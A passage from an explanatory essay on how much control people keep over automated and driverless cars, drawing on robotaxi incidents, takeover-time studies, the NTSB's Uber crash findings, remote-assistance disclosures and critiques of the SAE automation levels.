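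Some operators also ask passengers to do things that aren't part of the passenger's role in J3016. Zoox tells its riders to be observant throughout the trip and to report close calls or unexpected behaviour immediately. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* advises people to look out for swerving, sudden braking and missed stops. Riders who follow this advice are watching for faults they can't correct themselves, but they aren't supervising in SAE's sense because the car doesn't depend on them to do so.

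### When the car would not stop, or would not move

In December 2024 Mike Johns, an AI consultant, was riding to Phoenix airport in a Waymo when it began circling a car park. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) reported that Waymo's customer service could do little to stop it. The car went round eight times, according to *Passenger Got Trapped In Driverless Cab As It Endlessly Drove In Circles* (700WLW, 2025). A support agent told Johns that Waymo couldn't control the car directly and that he should use the app.

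In ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), Johns said he wondered whether he would have to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop. Waymo's software doesn't let passengers take over. Waymo put the delay at five minutes, and Johns caught his flight, but the incident shows that having a steering wheel doesn't make a robotaxi a dual-mode car for its passengers.

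A failure in Wuhan, China, was more dangerous. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the technology company Baidu stopped where they were, some in the fast lanes of elevated ring roads. Police blamed a "system malfunction". There were some collisions but no reported injuries, according to Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026).

A passenger surnamed Lu said he spent nearly two hours in the middle of the Third Ring Road with lorries speeding past on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he described calling for help from the car repeatedly, but the line cut off each time. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) that at least one passenger elsewhere opened the door and left, but others were afraid to step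 into the traffic.

A stop in the lane can be consistent with J3016, but the passengers still had to either stay in the car or walk across a motorway. If the cars were still drivable, a working steering wheel would have given anyone able to drive the option of taking over.

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man began punching the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The car stayed put because Waymo's cars stop when a person is close by. Griffith wrote in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that a taxi driver would have driven away. The passengers called Waymo's support staff, who said they wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing near it, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, the man moved far enough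 away for the car to leave. A police report supported Fulop's account, and Waymo called the attack rare.

Driving away might have injured the attacker, and a taxi driver would have had to weigh that risk against the danger to the passengers. People at Waymo had already made that decision when they designed the car to stop for anyone nearby and wrote the policy that the support staff followed. The three passengers had no part in it. A dual-mode car might not have changed that, because SAE allows a system to delay a handover to prevent a hazard, and a man standing beside the car could count as a hazard.

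Some passengers in that position do not want control of the car. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, told Griffith that five men on electric bikes had surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles and banged on the windows for about five minutes. He felt safer without a driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Fulop, by contrast, stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

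## Why not keep a human ready to take over?

Someone able to drive might have moved a stalled robotaxi out of the fast lane. Levels 2 and 3 keep such a person in the car, supervising constantly at Level 2 and waiting for an alert at Level 3. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they often drive badly just after taking over. Still, they catch some errors that the machine misses, and removing them would remove that check.

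### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, but much of its argument also applies to cars. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Operators must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

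Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

The operator also has to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act immediately has no time to do this.

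She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested regular periods of manual control or practice in a simulator. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds.

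The argument is somewhat weaker for cars than for plants, because a driver can often see the problem through the windscreen, and most people who own an automated car today have years of ordinary driving experience. That second advantage may not last. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

### How fast people take over, and how well

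In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps reading or watching a film, while the car drives itself. Then an alert sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time, averaged over all the experimental conditions, was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 85 metres in that time. Comparisons within the same study show what makes people slower or faster:

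| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower (few studies) |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower (few studies) |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 seconds slower |
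| Second takeover, rather than first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert by sound or vibration, rather than by a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |

A slow takeover isn't always a bad one. The longest mean takeover time, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. The effect of practice is more worrying, because most of these experiments tested people repeatedly, whereas an owner whose car hasn't issued a takeover request in months would be more like a first-timer.

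Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* describes a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 drivers took control after 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. Zhang and colleagues note that the published means leave out participants who never responded.

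A carmaker could give drivers more warning before they must take over, but it is hard to say how much. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. If the alert comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. The paper proposes that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies it compared, the recommended warning exceeded the typical takeover time by about six seconds on average.

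A human who takes over from the automation may need time to regain steady control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Either way, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane. Their eyes settled on the road sooner when the switch-off was predictable.

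*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments and found that side tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that compete with driving for the same abilities. It found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse. Another review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, links faster takeovers with harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. A dangerous situation can produce both a fast reaction and a bad outcome, so this link doesn't mean that taking over faster causes crashes.

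Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang's analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, so simulator results may make people look slower than they are on the road.

Taking over should be easier for drivers at Level 2, because they are already supposed to be watching. In Zhang's data they took 2.14 seconds on average, against 2.80 at Level 3 and above. It is less clear whether they actually watch. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research on these supervised systems as mixed, with only some studies finding that automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload.

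### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental system that Uber was developing to drive by itself on mapped routes. An employee in the driver's seat still had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

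| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
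| 1.5 | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but it discarded its record of her movements whenever it reclassified her, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

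Uber had also weakened the braking. Its engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. If the hardest braking they allowed could not prevent a crash, the system didn't brake that hard to soften the impact. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

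That left the operator as the main protection, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same road. She had completed the route 73 times before with the system driving.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it usually works. People are worse at noticing failures in more reliable systems.

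The NTSB found Uber partly responsible because it had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators too little and done too little about their complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, so the problem went beyond one careless employee.

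### Why carmakers retreated from Level 3

A Level 3 driver waits for an alert instead of constantly watching the road, which should suit human attention better, but three carmakers dropped or shelved their Level 3 features in 2025 and 2026.

BMW began selling its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, it cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. In practice, that mostly meant traffic jams. BMW left it out of the 2026 update of the 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

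Mercedes-Benz had a similar feature, Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that Mercedes was shelving it and would offer a supervised system in the updated S-Class instead. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

Cost and narrow domains explain much of this. S&P Global notes that BMW's system regularly switched itself off, which disappointed customers. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) also blames the price and the narrow domain, but adds that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem.

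There is less evidence on liability. motors.al's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026), which draws on the trade paper Automotive News, lists "legal issues" alongside high costs and low demand, but BMW's own reported reasons are commercial. A legal motive would still make sense, because a company that tells people they may look away can't easily blame them for doing so.

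Carmakers haven't given up on Level 3. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes is developing a later version of its Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, as well as a Level 4 system. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) describes the company's robotaxi project in Abu Dhabi and its plans with the chipmaker Nvidia for a Level 4 S-Class. BMW says it would return to Level 3 if it found a workable business model. China's forthcoming mandatory standard also allows for Level 3.

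The retreat is weak evidence about whether people can take over safely. A €6,000 feature that works mainly in traffic jams would be hard to sell even if every handover went perfectly. BMW and Mercedes have also replaced it with Level 2 systems, so in the short run carmakers are relying more on human vigilance.

### What a supervising person can still catch

People sometimes take over well. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In an earlier test, another Uber operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane. The test car hit a parked car, which was probably better than a head-on crash.

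Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, a situation the software handled badly. Yet Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and none of the company's 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The operators probably deserve some of the credit, though the records don't show how much. Pedestrians also wait for cars and get out of their way.

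A person on board can also notice mistakes that the system can't detect. The system only alerts a person if it detects a problem. On the fatal trip, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure because its software detected nothing wrong until the last 1.2 seconds. An attentive person would have seen a woman with a bicycle. Likewise, when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, with or without passengers, nobody on board had the job of stopping them.

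This is a better argument for Level 2 supervision than for Level 3. A Level 3 user who is reading when the car misjudges a pedestrian won't notice the mistake either. The takeover experiments provide little evidence about such cases, since 486 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from tests with an alert.

The extra check can also be automatic. Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg without anyone looking up. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking on, put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that warned operators who looked away for several seconds.

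### When the person makes the car safer

A supervising person makes the car safer only if they prevent more crashes than they cause. If the car makes *e* errors per million miles that would cause a crash without intervention, and the person catches a share *c* of them, the person prevents *e* × *c* crashes per million miles. That number must be greater than *h*, the number of crashes per million miles that the person causes by intervening wrongly.

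Suppose a crude system makes 100 such errors per million miles and its supervisor catches 80% of them, preventing 80 crashes. Then suppose a much better system makes one such error per million miles, and its supervisor, who has come to trust it, catches only 20%. That prevents one crash every five million miles. If the supervisor's own mistakes cause one crash every two million miles, the car would be safer without the supervisor. These numbers are invented, but complacency does tend to lower *c* as *e* falls. Both sides could therefore be right about different systems.

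The most direct test would be to run the same software on the same roads, assign supervisors to some of the cars at random, and compare the crashes. This would be ethical only once the system was good enough to drive unsupervised, and it would take an enormous number of miles because serious crashes are rare.

A cheaper method is to replay each real takeover in a simulator and estimate what would have happened if the person had done nothing. Researchers would have to count the takeovers that caused crashes as well as those that prevented them, and the estimate would depend on how realistically the simulator modelled other road users.

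For Level 3, the most useful evidence would come from owners who had gone months without a request to take over. Researchers would need to record how quickly each owner responded, if at all, and how well they drove over the next minute. If most owners still took over safely, Bainbridge's worry about lost practice would matter less for cars than it did for the industrial plants she wrote about.

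## Do remote staff put a human back in control?

Remote staff restore human control only to a limited extent. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, but its operator employs people elsewhere who can help when it gets stuck. They usually answer a question or suggest a path while the car keeps driving itself. They respond too slowly to prevent a crash, and most don't watch for the car's mistakes. Even so, their answers sometimes determine whether a car stops or goes, and those answers can be wrong.

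### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. SAE International gives two examples in J3016. In one, a car meets unannounced roadworks and signals that it can't get past. A remote assistant gives it a new path, which it follows. In the other, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to carry on.

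In both cases the remote assistant supplies only a route or a fact, and the system still performs the whole dynamic driving task. It steers along the new path, controls its speed and must brake if a worker steps out.

Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating in real time from somewhere other than the driver's seat. SAE counts even someone who stands beside a car and holds down a key-fob button while supervising its parking. A remote driver watches the road and can overrule the automated system. J3016 reserves the term "driving automation" for work done by hardware and software, so remote driving doesn't qualify.

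A Level 4 vehicle may sometimes have a remote driver. In another of SAE's examples, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard. The feature is still Level 4 because the system had already performed the fallback.

### One request, step by step

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven replied separately. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

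Motional described a typical request for help in its letter. A car reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic controls, stops safely and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, but not into the cabin. The agent may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.

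According to Waymo's letter, a car can keep driving and making decisions while it waits for advice, and it may request advice even when it could confidently proceed. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an answer arrives. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a request to check whether the cabin is clean.

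All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. A case in Austin, Texas, shows a limit to that safeguard. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus on 12 January. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

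A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is harder for it to check a remote agent's answer about something it was uncertain of. The Waymo in Austin still did all the driving, but the agent's mistake apparently determined whether it waited. The same could happen in SAE's example of the empty bag if the remote assistant misjudged what was inside.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated information. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staff weren't involved. It has not yet determined the cause.

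### Why remote staff can't make split-second decisions

Waymo puts the typical one-way delay between a car and its American staff at about 150 milliseconds. If the delay is the same in both directions, a car at 70 mph travels about nine metres during a signal's round trip. The remote worker also needs time to understand the scene and respond. Even the volunteers behind the wheel in the takeover experiments needed nearly three seconds on average.

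Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself, according to the NTSB. A remote agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Markey's office is concerned about longer delays, particularly the 250-millisecond delay for Waymo's staff in the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to advice that takes several seconds. The greater risk is that the scene changes while the agent is thinking, so the car has to check the scene again before it acts.

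Remote staff also can't replace the watchful supervisor discussed in the previous section. Waymo's agents don't continuously monitor its cars, and Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car sends a request. A car that misreads a situation without detecting the error won't send one, just as Uber's test car gave its operator no useful warning before it hit Elaine Herzberg.

### What operators disclose

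The companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's office give these details:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep forward |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
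| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | No |

Tesla is the clear exception on remote driving. According to its letter, staff can take direct control to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can do so only after every other intervention has failed, and the car must be stationary when they begin. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets an agent prompt a car stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

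Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The actual ratio is probably lower because some of the fleet is always off the road, but Waymo withheld the figure as confidential. About half the agents were in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. A US-based team handles collisions and other complex events.

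None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles receive help, but Waymo's other figures show the most time its agents could spend on an average ride. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week. If the agents were never idle, they would have about one minute and 45 seconds per ride. So they can't closely supervise most rides, though the Austin case shows that a very short exchange can still matter.

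Motional did release one trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That suggests its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but a smaller share doesn't show whether they need less help overall.

Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its agents every six months.

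In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (2026), an industry programme run by an affiliate of SAE International, published voluntary guidance intended to make such training more consistent. It recommends basic topics and teaching methods, tests after training, and refresher and remedial courses. It also covers how to measure assistants' performance, design the screens they use and look after their well-being. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance and has announced plans for a bill on staff location, delays, qualifications and reporting. Germany already requires a human technical supervisor for driverless cars.

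### When many cars ask at once

A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city, and many Waymos needed help at once.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes checked with a remote agent first. The company described a "concentrated spike" in requests and a "backlog" that left cars blocking traffic, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. Jacobs writes in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that dozens of cars stopped at junctions and that towing firms reported a surge of calls. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the episode "dangerous and unacceptable".

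The cars depended on people here partly because Waymo had designed them to seek confirmation. That caution probably makes sense at a single broken traffic light, but it worked badly when hundreds of lights failed together. Waymo's system also sends each request only to an agent certified for that type of question, which may have lengthened the queue. Human taxi drivers wouldn't have had this problem, because each could have judged the junction alone.

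More staff would help, and Waymo has since said it improved its ability to bring in extra people during a crisis. Waymo could also change when its cars request remote help. Zoox told Markey it puts fewer robotaxis into service if its remote staff become too busy, although that may not help cars already stuck in traffic.

### The puzzle at Level 5

J3016 lists remote assistants among the people who may support a Level 5 vehicle, and the consortium's training guidance also covers Level 5. Yet SAE defines remote assistance as help with a situation the system "cannot manage". It seems odd for a car that can drive wherever a skilled person could to need advice about roadworks.

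The two definitions aren't strictly contradictory. Level 5 requires the system to perform the driving task and the fallback, and an assistant takes over neither. A car that stops safely at the roadworks and waits for a new path has done both. J3016's Level 5 exceptions also leave room for assistance. An assistant might tell a car waiting at a flooded road which other routes are open, which would help a human driver too.

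Regular dependence on remote staff is harder to reconcile with Level 5. A car that needs their help with ordinary roadworks can finish its trip only where it has a working data connection. Waymo designed its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they can't maintain a stable link to remote staff. If a car can't drive through a valley that has no mobile coverage, but any competent person could, its operational design domain is limited, so it is Level 4.

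A reasonable test would be to switch off the connection and see whether the car could still complete almost every trip that a skilled driver could. If so, remote assistance is a convenience, and the car could still be Level 5. It's difficult to judge how close today's cars are to Level 5 because J3016 doesn't specify how much help is too much, and the companies don't disclose how often they provide it.

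### Police and emergency crews

Police officers, firefighters and road workers can also direct a driverless car, most simply by signaling to it as they would to a human driver. SAE gives the example of an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The officer doesn't become a remote driver, because the car still has to detect the instruction and respond to it.

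Waymo's cars have struggled with this, as the recall over officers' hand signals showed. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a rolling roadblock that one of them tried to pass in November, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. Hogan hadn't heard of the practice before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the first one he met. He argues that driving involves social interaction as well as following rules. A robotaxi may also have to judge whether the person waving it through a red light is really a police officer, or what to do if an officer sends it towards a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

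Emergency crews can also contact the operator, which J3016 describes as the responsible party in dealings with the authorities. Waymo's US-based response team talks to police and arranges towing. The company says it has trained more than 30,000 emergency responders worldwide to deal with its cars.

If that doesn't work, someone may have to get in and drive. Police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymos at least six times within several months, sometimes at crime scenes, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). In August 2025, one of the cars got stuck in slow traffic near a fire on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, California. Remote assistance couldn't get it moving, and about half an hour after the call a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park. At a hearing in San Francisco in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained that emergency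 crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance.

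## Do the levels describe human control well?

The SAE levels adequately describe who does the driving, but they are a poor guide to how much control people have over it. A level doesn't show whether a person can do the job it assigns, what a passenger may ask the car to do, or how often people help the car remotely. SAE International's general answer to critics is that J3016 only describes features and "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". This answers some criticisms better than others.

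### Jobs that people can't do

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 after his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if he wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga (2020) reply in *Unsafe At Any Level* that such crashes are foreseeable and that the levels are partly to blame.

Canellas and Haga mainly criticize Level 2, which leaves the driver to do whatever the system can't, mostly watching. Human-factors researchers call this leftover allocation. Canellas and Haga compare it to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may stop without notice, you must then finish the job immediately, and any failure is your fault.

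They argue that engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long, and the evidence on supervision and complacency largely supports them. But they overstate the problem in calling it "all but impossible" for such a driver to make an informed decision in an emergency, since some drivers do take over in time.

SAE can answer that J3016 describes which tasks a design leaves to the driver without recommending the design. A maker could add a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, or block the system on roads where supervision is hard, and the feature would still be Level 2. On this view, the blame falls on makers who leave out these safeguards and on regulators who treat the level as sufficient.

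Canellas and Haga aim much of their criticism at regulators. They refer to "NHTSA's levels" because the regulator adopted SAE's scheme. They also cite Thomas Sheridan, who devised the original levels of automation with William Verplank in 1978. Sheridan said in 2018 that such levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and he gave NHTSA's categories as a key example of levels that don't suit their context.

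Still, the same reply shows a weakness in the levels. If a car that watches its driver closely and a car that doesn't are both Level 2, a buyer can't tell from the level which one makes the driver's job manageable.

### The dispute over Level 3

Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki dispute SAE's definition of Level 3. The definition is easy to criticize because safety at that level sometimes depends on someone who is allowed to look away.

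Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the driving-technology company Mobileye, want to drop the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. According to *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024), they call it unnecessary and think it can produce failures by design. Under Mobileye's scheme, a car that lets its driver look away must be able to make itself safe if the driver doesn't take over when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

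SAE's best defence is that companies have sold Level 3 features, so people need a name for them. Even a government that wanted to ban eyes-off driving without a guaranteed safe stop would have to define what it was banning. The objection is to the design, and J3016's definition helps critics state it. But the definition also makes the design look like a normal step towards Level 4, an impression Mobileye's executives want to avoid.

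### Roads, rules and remote workers

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argue that the levels hide the roads, rules and remote workers that automation depends on. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, owe their Level 4 label largely to barriers.

SAE already asks people to state the operational design domain along with the level, which partly answers the criticism. But the criticism still holds for remote staff, because neither the level nor the domain shows how often they help a car.

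Some researchers would build the domain into the label. Betz and colleagues describe a proposal by Chen and others to split Level 4 into five grades, from 4-A for dedicated guideways to 4-E for "disorganized" areas. Their own scheme keeps the SAE level as a "level of responsibility". It adds a code for the domain and a readiness score from 1 to 9, adapted from a NASA scale, on which 9 means commercial use without a safety driver. These are their entries for two systems as of 2024, written out in words:

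| | Waymo in San Francisco | Mercedes-Benz's motorway feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | 3 |
| Country | United States | Germany and United States |
| Other road users | Any | Any |
| Roads | Motorways and city streets | Motorways without roadworks |
| Conditions | Day or night, dry or wet, no ice or snow | Dry daylight only |
| Speed | Under 60 km/h | Under 60 km/h |
| Other limits | San Francisco only | Needs a vehicle ahead and no glare |
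| Readiness | 9 | 9 |

The levels alone make the two systems look one step apart. The other rows show how much less the Mercedes could do. When Betz and colleagues tried it, it also prompted the driver to take over after detecting cold weather. The scheme would also have shown Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026, which did not change Waymo's level.

Level 5 adds almost nothing to a scheme like this, because it would be a Level 4 system with "any" in every row that describes the domain. Betz and colleagues keep the category but set it aside, because they didn't expect such a system for decades.

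### Control and automation on separate scales

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing automation on a single scale. He starts from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. He thinks designers learned from these levels that more automation must mean less human control, and that SAE adopted this "unnecessary trade-off".

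He proposes a grid instead, with automation increasing from left to right and human control from bottom to top:

- **Low automation, low control:** a mousetrap or a land mine.
- **Low automation, high control:** a bicycle or a piano, where doing it yourself is the point.
- **High automation, low control:** an airbag or a pacemaker, which has to act faster than a person could.
- **High automation, high control:** Shneiderman's usual goal for complex tasks.

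His example of the last is a painkiller pump. The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and the pump uses sensors and patient data to choose a dose and prevent an overdose. The sensors can't measure how much it hurts, so the pump relies on the patient for that. Shneiderman also marks danger zones at the edges of the grid. A car that a drunk person can start has too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had too much automation, because its designers left a flight-control system out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it.

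Shneiderman rates cars from 1980 as having high human control and modest automation, and the self-driving cars of 2020 as having high automation but inadequate human control. He hopes that cars will have plenty of both by 2040.

A present-day robotaxi belongs close to Shneiderman's 2020 cars. It ranks somewhat above the airbag in human control, since passengers choose the destination and can ask the car to pull over. People in a lift have roughly the same control, and Shneiderman praises lifts for combining automation with appropriate control. But a lift moves in a shaft, so its passengers have little to choose except the floor. Driving on a street involves many more decisions, and a robotaxi's passengers make few of them.

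A dual-mode Level 5 car would be at least as far to the right on the grid and usually higher up, because its owner could drive. How much higher depends on how readily the car hands over control. If a child ran into the road while the car was driving itself, the owner would have no more control over the car's response than over an airbag. The car's position on the grid therefore changes from moment to moment.

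The grid also doesn't show whose control it measures. Shneiderman imagines regional centres that supervise thousands of cars, much as air-traffic controllers supervise planes. These centres would increase human control over traffic without giving passengers any. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control.

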